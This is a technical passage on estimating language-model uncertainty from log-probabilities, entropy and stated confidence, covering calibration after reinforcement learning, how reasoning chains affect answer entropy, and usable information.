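The log-probability of an answer, ln p(y|x), is the answer's surprisal with the sign reversed. Of the scores that need only one answer, it takes the least compute. It adds almost none, because the model already calculates the token probabilities as it writes.

Dividing an answer's log-probability by its number of tokens gives the length-normalised log-probability, and perplexity is e raised to minus that value. The earlier three-token answer, with a surprisal of 0.34 nats per token, has a perplexity of 1.41. The maximum sequence probability is the probability of the most probable text the model could write. *LM-Polygraph* (2023), a software library of uncertainty scores, includes this score, perplexity and semantic entropy.

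### What the top answer's probability fixes

Suppose a question has K possible answers and the most probable one has probability p_max. No answer has a smaller surprisal than −ln p_max, so the average surprisal, which is the entropy, can't be smaller either. To find an upper limit, split the choice into two stages: whether the answer is the top one and, if it isn't, which rival it is. The chain rule then gives

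H(Y|X=x) = H₂(p_max) + (1 − p_max) × H(rivals)

Here H₂(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of a two-way choice, and H(rivals) is the entropy among the other answers when the top one is excluded. That entropy is at most ln(K − 1), which it reaches when all the rivals are equally likely. So

−ln p_max ≤ H(Y|X=x) ≤ H₂(p_max) + (1 − p_max) ln(K − 1)

| p_max | −ln p_max | Entropy with one rival | Entropy with forty equal rivals |
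|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 2.15 |

When the top answer has nearly all the probability, the entropy must be small. If its probability is only 0.6, the entropy can be more than three times as large with forty other answers as with one, even though the top answer's log-probability is the same. For free text, the upper limit on entropy is too loose to be useful. With 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token texts and a top probability of 0.6, the limit is about 44 nats.

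The two measures can also rank questions differently. Suppose the top answer to one question has probability 0.6 and one alternative, while the top answer to another has probability 0.7 and forty equally likely alternatives. The entropies are 0.67 and 1.72 nats, so the second question has higher entropy even though its top answer is more probable. If the model is calibrated, that answer is right 70% of the time, against 60% for the first. Log-probability is therefore more useful than entropy for deciding whether to trust the top answer, while entropy is more useful for measuring how widely the alternatives are spread.

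### The argument for using a single answer

Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) give a formal argument for this preference in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*. They start from proper scoring rules, which penalise probability forecasts in such a way that reporting the true probabilities minimises the average penalty. The logarithmic score is one such rule. Its penalty is the surprisal of the outcome, and if outcomes follow the model's own distribution, the average penalty is the entropy.

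The zero-one score is another proper rule. Its penalty is 0 if the forecast's most probable outcome occurs and 1 otherwise. The average penalty is then 1 − p_max, which depends on only one text. Aichberger and colleagues replace 1 − p_max with −ln p_max, which ranks questions in the same order. This is the min-entropy, the lower bound given above.

The zero-one score depends only on whether the forecast's most probable answer is correct. A forecast that gives an answer probability 0.51 therefore always receives the same penalty as one that gives it 0.99. This rule is reasonable when a user will see only one answer. But the argument for −ln p_max depends on choosing this rule, and someone who cares about the rest of the distribution can still choose the logarithmic score.

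Finding the most probable text would require searching every possible text. Aichberger and colleagues instead use the greedy answer and call its surprisal G-NLL, for greedy negative log-likelihood. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text. For example, if the first token is A with probability 0.55 or B with probability 0.45, and their best continuations have probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 respectively, greedy decoding picks A and produces a text with probability 0.275, although a text starting with B has probability 0.405.

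In a simulation with 2,000 random distributions over four-token texts and a 20-token vocabulary, the greedy approximation was nevertheless accurate with high probability. Entropy estimates still varied substantially with several samples. Aichberger and colleagues also derive how many samples are enough for an estimate within ε nats of the true value, with probability 1 − δ, when sampling from the model itself:

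- For −ln p_max, (1/P) ln(1/δ) samples are enough, where P is the total probability of the texts within ε nats of the top one.
- For entropy, (R²/2ε²) ln(2/δ) samples are enough, where R is the range of possible log-probabilities.

With P = 0.3, R = 20, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, these come to ten and almost 3,000 samples, respectively. The second is a worst-case guarantee, and many distributions need far fewer.

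The experiments used six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three question sets, covering trivia, arithmetic and web searches. The models answered in short phrases or full sentences. Each entropy estimate used ten sampled answers, at a temperature tuned on separate questions, while G-NLL used only the greedy answer. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers, averaged over models and datasets.

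| Score | Short answers, graded by word overlap | Short answers, graded by a model | Sentences, graded by a model | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G-NLL | 0.826 | 0.720 | 0.617 | 0.721 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.807 | 0.709 | 0.606 | 0.707 |
| Sequence entropy | 0.779 | 0.691 | 0.563 | 0.677 |

Discrete semantic entropy was the best of the five sampling methods overall. G-NLL did only slightly better, but it would be preferable even if the two tied, because it needs a tenth as many answers. On full sentences from the instruction-tuned 70-billion-parameter model, however, G-NLL did worse, scoring 0.562 against 0.600 for discrete semantic entropy.

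The answer has to be the greedy one, or close to it. On the trivia questions, the log-probability of a single random sample was significantly worse at detecting errors than that of the greedy answer. Beam search, which tracks several partial answers at once and often finds a more probable answer, improved the results only slightly.

### Probability split among wordings

A log-probability applies to one wording of an answer, and any probability the model gives to other wordings of the same answer lowers it. In the capital-of-France example, "Paris" had probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "Rome" 0.1. The surprisal of "Paris" is 0.69 nats, the same as if the model were evenly split between Paris and Rome. But the two wordings that mean Paris have a combined probability of 0.9, so the surprisal of that meaning is only 0.11 nats.

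*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what a person who wants to submerge in water should use, and the options are a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. A language model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, leaving little for "whirlpool bath". Similarly, GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the other option was "U.S. of A."

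Their remedy scores each option by ln [p(y|x) / p(y|generic phrase)], which compares its probability after the question with its probability after a generic phrase such as "the answer is:". An option therefore no longer ranks lower merely because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on a set of elementary science questions from 33.2% to 58.0%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation for a text, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while length-normalised log-probability reached 77.2%. The corrected score is the logarithm of a ratio, not a probability, so one can't use it as p_max in the entropy bounds.

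Competition between wordings does not always change which option has the highest probability. According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), the top option stays the same if all the text outside the listed options has less total probability than the gap between the top two. If the top two have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, the outside text must have less than 0.3. The top option's score can still be misleading, because the total probability of all wordings with its meaning may be well above 0.5.

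Aichberger and colleagues define a version of their measure for meanings, the probability of the most likely cluster, but estimating it takes several samples, which removes the computational savings of using one answer. Asking for a short phrase instead takes less computation and leaves less room for rewording. This may be one reason every score in the table above did better on short answers than on sentences.

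### Length

Length normalisation stops long answers from looking uncertain merely because they are long, but it can also hide uncertainty about the token that matters most. Suppose a ten-token sentence has nine tokens with probability 0.99 and one, the name of a city, with probability 0.3. Its surprisal is 1.29 nats, or 0.13 per token. A one-token answer with probability 0.8 has a surprisal of 0.22 nats. Normalisation makes the sentence look more certain than the one-token answer because the nine easy tokens lower the average.

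Aichberger and colleagues found that normalising G-NLL lowered its average AUROC for every combination of model, answer style and grading method. The drop was largest for full-sentence answers, where AUROC fell from 0.649 to 0.532 for the 8-billion-parameter base model. *UMAS* (2026), which scores systems made of several language-model agents, also reports worse results with normalised log-probabilities.

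Some of the success of raw log-probability may come from response length. In the UMAS experiments, length alone predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66, which fell to 0.56 among responses of similar length. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, raw log-probability will catch some errors because it penalises length, without measuring certainty about the answer.

The grading method can make raw log-probability appear to predict correctness better than it does. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) compared seven grading methods on four models and four datasets. Several common methods count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, and these tend to mark down long answers even when they are right. Raw log-probability also penalises long answers, so it agrees with these grades partly because of length.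 With these methods, answer length alone was competitive with uncertainty scores, but it came last when a language model did the grading. On 450 answers labelled by people, the language-model judges agreed best with the human labels.

Santilli and colleagues suggest that this bias inflated the ranking of maximum sequence probability in *LM-Polygraph*. That benchmark scored each method by how much answer quality improved when the most uncertain answers were rejected, where 0 is no better than random rejection and 1 is perfect. For one model on questions about a passage, graded by word overlap, maximum sequence probability scored 0.35, semantic entropy 0.32 and perplexity 0.11. On German-to-English translation, perplexity scored 0.41 and the other two scored 0.32. The bias may also explain part of the G-NLL result, since G-NLL's lead over discrete semantic entropy on short answers shrinks from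 0.019 to 0.011 when a model grades the answers.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers, whose raw probabilities become extremely small. The normalised version of the paper's uncertainty score did best with a reasoning model whose responses averaged 1,740 tokens. That score also uses the variety among several sampled answers, so the result may not carry over to the log-probability of a single answer. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) warns that normalisation can itself introduce a length bias.

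### Temperature

Some software reports token probabilities after applying the temperature setting, which can change how questions rank, so log-probabilities are comparable only at the same temperature. Suppose two questions both have a one-token top answer with probability 0.5 at temperature 1. The first has a single alternative with probability 0.5, and the second has fifty alternatives with probability 0.01 each. At temperature 0.5, the top answer to the first question still has probability 0.5, but the top answer to the second has 0.98. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of every top answer approaches 1 unless there is an exact tie, and the score no longer distinguishes between questions.

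### Calibration after further training

The top answer's probability is a good guide to correctness only if the model is calibrated. Base models often are, but models with further training often are not. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for each right answer, which encourages it to put most of its probability on one answer. Suppose that, given the evidence, answer A has a 70% chance of being right and B has a 30% chance. A model that samples A and B at those rates is right 58% of the time, while one that always says A is right 70% of the time. Training on reward alone therefore pushes the model's probability for A towards 1, even though A is still wrong 30% of the time.

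Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and one trained to imitate example responses were both fairly well calibrated. The third, which was also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected responses (direct preference optimisation), was significantly miscalibrated. This fits their explanation of calibration, since imitation training uses cross-entropy but preference training does not.

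Developers train many reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each final answer. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, report that this makes models excessively confident in wrong answers. They found that the weight changes that most improve accuracy conflict with those that most improve calibration. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also reports that calibration gets worse under GRPO, a widely used algorithm for this kind of training. Both papers propose modified training methods and report that these reduce miscalibration while preserving or improving accuracy.

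Reasoning models can also be poorly calibrated when they weren't trained directly with rewards. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means it learned from the larger model's outputs. On school science questions, confidence based on its raw log-probabilities had a calibration error of 0.58, compared with 0.16 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.13 for the small model Phi-2. These models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

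For reasoning models, it also matters which probability one uses. The probability of the final answer after one piece of reasoning is p(y|x, z), which is often close to 1 once the reasoning has reached a conclusion. In the earlier word problem, answer A has probability 0.90 after the equation but only 0.70 given the question alone. Summing the log-probabilities of the whole output gives ln p(z, y|x), which mostly measures how predictable the wording of the reasoning was.

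### Asking the model, or asking it several times

Three other scores are common alternatives. Sample agreement, also called self-consistency, is the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one. P(True) is the probability the model gives to "True" when shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* computes this score as P(True) / [P(True) + P(False)], using the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the first token of the reply. Stated confidence is a number the model writes when asked how likely its answer is to be right. It requires no access to token probabilities, and the model can give it in the same response as the answer.

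*Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that a comparison between these scores can easily depend on the set-up. Kim and Kang had five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer questions from four datasets and state their confidence. They kept the answers, stated confidence and grades fixed, and measured the length-normalised probability of each answer after different prompts.

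| Score | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Answer probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Answer probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.757 | 0.308 |

Stated confidence therefore detects errors better than answer probability in one set-up and worse in the other. Most of the change came from the instruction to give a short guess. Without that instruction, the model is probably more likely to write a full sentence, so a bare phrase gets a low probability whether or not it is right. The average answer probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt. Log-probabilities recorded while the model writes its answer avoid this problem, but even with those, average confidence was higher than accuracy for all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

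Other comparisons disagree about which score is best:

- Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, while agreement with three extra samples had only 0.765 and 0.790. The models made just nine and eight errors, so these figures are imprecise. In six of the 17 errors, all the samples agreed on the wrong answer.
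- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used 50 graduate-level science questions. Sample agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Stated confidence was better for choosing which answers to reject. All the differences were within the margin of error.
- *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) was close to chance on questions about tables, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.61 for three models. For Gemini, P(True) scored 0.507 and stated confidence 0.812.
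- Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on trivia, school mathematics and programming, with models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families. Two methods that measure the similarity between sampled answers did best overall, although the results varied with the task and with whether the models reasoned first.

The broadest of these comparisons favours sampling, and the smaller ones show how much the ranking depends on the model and task. P(True) has the weakest record. It also did poorly in *LM-Polygraph*, scoring 0.08 on the passage questions, compared with 0.35 for maximum sequence probability.

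Asking a model to state its confidence takes little compute, but the result is sensitive to the prompt's wording. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the scores changed by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Kim and Kang found that models gave nearly the same confidence to a correct answer and a plausible wrong one when someone else supplied the answer. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) found in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that, for agents that work through many steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

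*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than comparable models without extended reasoning. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt included three examples of slow, self-questioning reasoning, which suggests that the reasoning itself improves calibration. This is compatible with the reports of overconfidence, because a reasoning model can be overconfident but less so than a model that answers immediately.

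*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained with verifiable rewards still systematically overstate their confidence. When training also rewards calibrated statements, the stated numbers tend to collapse to a few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) attributes this collapse to reinforcement learning, because the model learns only from the numbers it writes. A model that rarely writes "35%" therefore gets little training on when 35% would be right.

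### Which log-probabilities can users see?

Anyone who runs a model with downloadable weights can read all its token probabilities. Commercial interfaces expose less, and what they expose changes between models. OpenAI's interface can return log-probabilities for the 20 most probable tokens at each position with GPT-4.1 nano, which does not reason before answering, as a user demonstrated in the forum thread *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*

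Reasoning models often don't provide log-probabilities. In another thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for models in the GPT-5 series. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports getting log-probabilities from those two models with reasoning switched off, but only an empty list when the output had to follow a fixed format. The developer wanted to use them as confidence scores for classification labels, where a fixed format is especially useful. OpenAI has since superseded these models. Its official reference, *Create chat completion*, warns that support for parameters varies by model, particularly for newer reasoning models.

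Access to log-probabilities can also depend on the interface a developer uses. According to a reply in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Gemini did not yet return them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The user had been trying Gemini 2.0 Flash, so this too may have changed. Where an interface returns only text, developers have to rely on the model's stated confidence or pay for repeated samples.

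## What does reasoning do to the entropy of the answer?

When a model reasons before it answers, its answer distribution can change with every sentence it writes. The question-level answer entropy measures the spread of that distribution before the reasoning starts, and the prefix answer entropy measures it partway through or at the end. The difference between them depends on how much the answer varies between sampled chains of thought ("chains" for short).

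### The chain rule for reasoning

Given the question, the earlier formula for the mutual information between reasoning and answer simplifies to

I(Y;Z|X) = E ln [ p(y|x,z) / p(y|x) ] = H(Y|X) − H(Y|X,Z)

where E is the average over questions and over the reasoning and answers that the model would produce. So the question-level entropy has two parts. The reasoning settles one part, I(Y;Z|X), and the other part, H(Y|X,Z), remains when the reasoning is complete.

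The same formula works step by step. If Z_<k is the reasoning before step k and Z_≤k also includes step k, adding up the changes in entropy gives

I(Y;Z|X) = Σ_k [ H(Y|X,Z_<k) − H(Y|X,Z_≤k) ] = Σ_k I(Y;Z_k|X,Z_<k)

None of these terms can be negative. Before each step, the model's answer distribution is the average of its answer distributions after each possible next step, weighted by how likely the model is to write that step. The entropy of an average of distributions is at least as large as the average of their entropies. So under the model's own distribution, answer entropy can't rise on average as the reasoning gets longer.

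A single chain can still raise the entropy of the answer, as the rough estimate did in the earlier word problem. Suppose that partway through a chain, the answer "12" has probability 0.99 and "7" has 0.01, and the model then checks its work. With probability 0.98 the check succeeds, and "12" becomes certain. With probability 0.02 the check suggests that the model may have misread the question, and the two answers become equally likely. The average probability of "12" is still 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.99. The entropy falls from 0.06 nats to zero in 49 chains out of 50 and rises to 0.69 nats in the other one, so the average entropy falls to 0.01 nats.

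The average probability of each answer, including the right one, stays the same throughout the reasoning. Entropy would therefore fall on average even if the reasoning were nonsense, as long as the model's answer depended on it. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues prove that if the reasoning in the training text is informative about the answers, a model that matches that text closely enough will also write reasoning that is informative about its own answers. They point out that those answers may be wrong.

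### A 99% answer that the model gives 60% of the time

Suppose a model can follow either of two chains of reasoning on a problem. Chain A nearly always ends in "12" and chain B nearly always ends in "7".

| | Probability of the chain | "12" | "7" | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain A | 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.06 nats |
| Chain B | 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.06 nats |
| Averaged over both | | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.67 nats |

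The question-level entropy is 0.67 nats, the entropy after either chain is 0.06, and the mutual information between chain and answer is 0.62 (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). Someone who sees chain A and a reported probability of 99% can't tell that the model would give a different answer four times in ten. The 99% is accurate as the probability of "12" after chain A, but it leaves out the chance that the model would have written the other chain.

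The averaged distribution is also a better forecast, on average, than the distribution after a single chain. If "12" is right, its surprisal is 0.51 nats under the averaged distribution, but 1.85 nats on average after a single chain, because chain B gives it a probability of 0.01. If "7" is right, the figures are 0.91 and 2.77. For any question with one right answer, the right answer's surprisal, averaged over chains, is at least as large as its surprisal under the averaged distribution. This doesn't show that reasoning is harmful, since the averaged distribution also uses reasoning. A model that had to answer immediately might do much worse than either the averaged distribution or a single chain.

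Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied this effect in models that answer questions about images. In one example the right answer was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 inches both with and without reasoning. Its probability for "3 inches" rose sharply as the reasoning approached that conclusion, and ended up higher than without reasoning. They tested four open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on four datasets. Reasoning usually improved accuracy, but it made scores based on the probabilities of the answer tokens worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable, and often became more so. The pattern was stronger in a model trained to reason than in one only prompted to.

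They attribute the higher confidence to the chain already containing the conclusion by the time the model writes its answer, which makes the answer tokens easy to predict whether or not the conclusion is right. Experiments that masked parts of the reasoning gave results consistent with this. Chain length doesn't explain the higher confidence, because confidence was lower on average for longer chains.

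Sequence entropy, one of the scores that got worse, uses several samples. More samples don't help if the program scores each answer only after its own chain. In the two-chain example, averaging −ln p(y|x,z) over many samples gives 0.06 nats, although the answers split 60 to 40. That average estimates H(Y|X=x,Z), the entropy that remains after the reasoning. To estimate the question-level entropy, H(Y|X=x), one has to count the final answers or average each answer's probability across chains before taking the logarithm.

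*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports an even larger effect in a text model with 8 billion parameters. A higher answer log-probability predicted a right answer with reasoning switched off, but a wrong answer when the same model used reasoning. The two-chain example explains why the score might become uninformative, but not why a higher score would predict a wrong answer. The paper also tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence, on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations did better than a plain majority vote.

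### Which entropy for which decision?

Deciding whether to rely on a model's answer or send the question to a person requires either the question-level entropy or the share of chains that end in the most common answer. The prefix entropy measures how much the answer could still change if a chain continued, so it is the quantity needed to decide whether to stop that chain early. A prefix entropy near zero is a reason to stop the chain, but another chain might reach a different answer.

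The mutual information measures how much uncertainty a single chain misses on average. Suppose a user asks the model to pick either 12 or 7 at random. After any chain, the model might still give them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The question-level entropy would be 0.67 nats, the same as in the mathematical example, but the mutual information would be zero, so one chain would be enough to reveal all the uncertainty. In the mathematical example, one chain reveals less than a tenth of it, and finding the rest requires more chains. Comparing the chains could also show where they differ, which might help a person find the mistake.

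One can estimate the prefix entropy by keeping the reasoning so far and sampling different continuations. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues did this for one chain per question, sampling 16 continuations at regular checkpoints and counting the final answers. Their experiments on sixteen models and four datasets took about 1,000 hours on A100 processors. With only 16 continuations, the estimate will usually be too low when many answers are possible. One chain per question is enough to estimate averages across a test, but estimating the mutual information for one question takes several chains.

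A method that takes less compute interrupts the chain and computes the probability of an answer at that point. *PiCSAR* (2025) computes ln p(y|x, z_≤j) after each sentence j, where y is the answer that the chain eventually reaches. It counts a sentence as a peak if this value exceeds the 95th percentile of the values from chains that solved the same problem correctly. For Llama-3.1-8B, the chains with the lowest proportion of peaks averaged 65 sentences and were right 44% of the time. Those with the highest proportion averaged 16 sentences and were right 53% of the time. Since the groups differ so much in length, it is hard to tell whether the proportion of peaks itself matters.

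Interrupting a chain also changes the quantity being measured. The probability of an immediate answer doesn't account for the rest of the reasoning the model would have written, so the guarantee about average entropy no longer applies. A model might guess confidently if interrupted at the start, but become less sure after writing a sentence that reveals a difficulty.

### Why does reasoning help if the question already fixes the answer?

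The question "What is 17 × 24?" determines its answer, 408. Let X be the question, Z the written working and Y* the right answer, as distinct from the model's answer Y. Then H(Y*|X) is zero, because someone who knows the question and can calculate without limit can work out the answer. The mutual information I(Y*;Z|X) can't exceed this entropy, so it is also zero. By Shannon's definition, correct working therefore adds no information about the right answer to what the question already provides. Yet models solve more mathematical problems when they write out their working.

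The puzzle also arises outside mathematics. A model with fixed weights and no outside tools computes its reasoning from the question and some random numbers. The random numbers carry no information about the right answer, so the reasoning can't provide any beyond what the question already provides. In the two-chain example, the chain carries 0.62 nats of information about the answer the model will give and none about the right answer.

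The model's entropy is above zero because its computation is limited. It does a fixed amount of calculation for each token, so it may be unable to reach the answer in one step. Writing out intermediate results gives it more calculation and lets each step build on the last. Shannon's theory does not account for the amount of calculation needed. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) lists this problem among three apparent paradoxes of information theory: deterministic processing cannot increase information, yet mathematicians derive new knowledge from axioms by reasoning alone.

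### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define entropy relative to a class of predictors, which they call V. The class might contain all linear models, or all the networks one can get by fine-tuning a particular language model. The V-entropy is the lowest average surprisal that any predictor in the class can achieve:

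H_V(Y|X) = inf_{f∈V} E[ −ln f[x](y) ]

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to y after seeing x. The usable information, or V-information, is the reduction in V-entropy from seeing X rather than no input:

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V contains every possible function, these become Shannon's entropy and mutual information. A smaller class gives the same or a higher entropy. Xu and colleagues require that predictors be able to ignore their input, which ensures that usable information is never negative on average. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that it can still be negative for a single example, when the predictor would have done better without the input.

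*Data Checklist* (2024) and *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) use a conditional version, which measures what one variable adds to another. For reasoning, the measure is H_V(Y*|X) − H_V(Y*|X,Z).

Suppose each question is a long random string of zeros and ones, and the answer is whether the number of ones is even or odd. Suppose also that V contains only predictors that see just the last token of their input. The last digit doesn't help predict the answer, so H_V(Y*|X) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, although the Shannon entropy is zero. If a chain works through the string and writes the running parity, "even" or "odd", after each digit, its last token is the answer and the V-entropy drops to zero. The chain has provided 0.69 nats of usable information but no Shannon information.

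Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. To a reader with unlimited computation, the encrypted text is as informative as the original, but a practical reader learns almost nothing from it until somebody decrypts it. They describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. *Data Checklist* argues that there is no violation, because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the theorem concerns Shannon information, which is a different quantity from usable information.

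Usable information therefore explains how reasoning can help when the question already determines the answer. But the amount of usable information depends on V, so a figure for it is hard to interpret without knowing which predictors V allows. A model's answer entropy is also not a V-entropy, because it is the average surprisal of the model's own answers, whereas V-entropy is the average surprisal of the right answers under the best predictor in V. The two can differ widely if the model is confidently wrong.

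Finzi and colleagues define a related quantity by limiting running time. Among all programs that can compute the probabilities in at most T steps, they choose the one with the smallest sum of program length and average surprisal of the data. That average surprisal is the time-bounded entropy. They call the program's length epiplexity and use it as a measure of learnable structure. Counting the length penalises a program that stores a long list of answers.

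A pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random seed into a long string that looks random, shows how much a limit on running time can matter. If the seed has k bits and the output has n, the output's Shannon entropy is at most k bits, but Finzi and colleagues prove that its time-bounded entropy is almost n bits for any observer limited to a practical (polynomial) running time. The chain rule doesn't generally hold for time-bounded entropy. The entropy of two things together, minus the entropy of one, may not equal the conditional entropy of the other, so the division of entropy between reasoning and answer doesn't carry over.

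### Measuring each step with a second model

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, measure how much each step of a chain helps to predict the right answer. They train a second model, the supervisor, to predict that answer from the question and the steps so far. If g is the supervisor's probability, the gain from step j is

ln g(y*|x, z_≤j) − ln g(y*|x, z_<j)

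The method divides this quantity by the number of tokens in the answer and averages the result over many chains. It needs questions with known answers, but nobody has to label individual steps as right or wrong. The underlying theory assumes that once a model reaches a necessary step that its training did not equip it to perform, nothing it writes afterwards adds information about the right answer.

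Ton and colleagues present the average gain as an estimate of the Shannon mutual information between the step and the right answer, given the earlier steps. For arithmetic, this mutual information is zero at every step because the question already determines the answer. The positive gains they report are better understood as usable information, which measures how much a step helps a supervisor that can't work out the answer for itself. With a stronger supervisor, the gains from the same chains would probably be smaller.

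They compare the method with an outcome reward model, a classifier that estimates from a partial chain whether the final answer will be right. The table gives the average results for three tests.

| Test | Step | Information gain | Classifier's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3x | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| | 2y | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| | 3x + 2y | 0.027 | 0.24 |
| GSM8K | Addition | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| | Multiplication (always wrong) | 0.026 | 0.024 |
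| | Division | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| | Subtraction | 1.06 | 0.013 |
| PRM800K | Rated correct | 0.168 | 0.744 |
| | Rated neutral | −0.011 | 0.745 |
| | Rated wrong | 0.058 | 0.734 |

In the arithmetic test, Llama-3-8B received two numbers below 100,000, x and y, and had to calculate 3x, 2y and their sum. It got the three steps right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time. The gain was low at the third step, where most errors occurred. The classifier did not single out this step because the errors mostly arose when one number was large and the other small. It could estimate the chance of failure from the question alone, so its estimate never changed during the chain. The gain doesn't measure accuracy, though, because the second step was right more often than the first but had a much smaller gain.

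Ton and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite solutions to GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so that every multiplication was wrong. They then selected solutions so that subtraction, though done correctly, appeared only alongside these errors. The classifier wrongly treated subtraction as a sign of failure, while the information gain singled out multiplication. The planted errors, such as 12 × 2 = 46, are blunter than most natural ones.

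The high gain for subtraction is hard to reconcile with the theory, which predicts no further gain after a false step. In all three sample solutions the paper prints, a subtraction follows a false multiplication. The gain may still be high because some later steps don't depend on the false result. In one of those solutions, the model correctly subtracts 16 empty chairs from 40 after getting the room's total capacity wrong.

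PRM800K is a more realistic test. It contains solutions to competition problems by a version of GPT-4, with human ratings for each step. Steps rated correct had about three times the average gain of steps rated wrong, but neutral steps had the lowest average, which was negative. Mutual information cannot be negative, but an average gain can be if it covers only selected steps or if the supervisor predicts badly.

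The method is less reliable for individual steps than these averages suggest. On PRM800K it classified 74% of steps correctly, compared with 69% for the classifier, but it wrongly flagged 37% of correct steps, compared with the classifier's 18%. On GSM8K its accuracy was 72%, and it wrongly flagged 62% of correct steps. In the arithmetic test it wrongly flagged only 2% of correct steps but missed about half of the errors. Its highest accuracy was 96%, on an artificial task in which a program applied five operations to a list of numbers and made its errors at a known step.

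Training the supervisor also takes considerable compute. Ton and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, for most of the tests and a fine-tuned copy of Llama-3-8B for the arithmetic. To draw conclusions about a type of step, such as multiplication, a person or program must first sort the steps by type.

### Peaks at "Wait"

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) examine the model's internal states instead of training a second model. At each token of the reasoning, they record the last-layer hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes the next token's probabilities. They also give the model only the right answer and record the resulting state. They then estimate how strongly the two states depend on each other, using 100 problems from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems.

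Mutual information is hard to estimate between lists of thousands of numbers. Qian and colleagues therefore use the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which tests whether items that are similar in one representation also tend to be similar in the other:

HSIC = tr(K_X H K_Y H) / (n − 1)²

K_X and K_Y are tables of similarities among n items in each representation, H is a matrix that subtracts the averages, and tr sums the diagonal. With the paper's similarity function, HSIC is zero in theory when the representations are independent. It indicates whether they are dependent, but it is not measured in nats.

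Most tokens had low, stable values, with occasional sharp peaks. Qian and colleagues count a token as a peak if its value exceeds the third quartile by more than 1.5 times the distance between the first and third quartiles. Across six reasoning models, peaks made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of tokens. About 0.35% of values from a normal distribution exceed the same threshold, so the lowest figure is close to what chance would produce and the highest is far above it, though a skewed distribution would also produce extra peaks.

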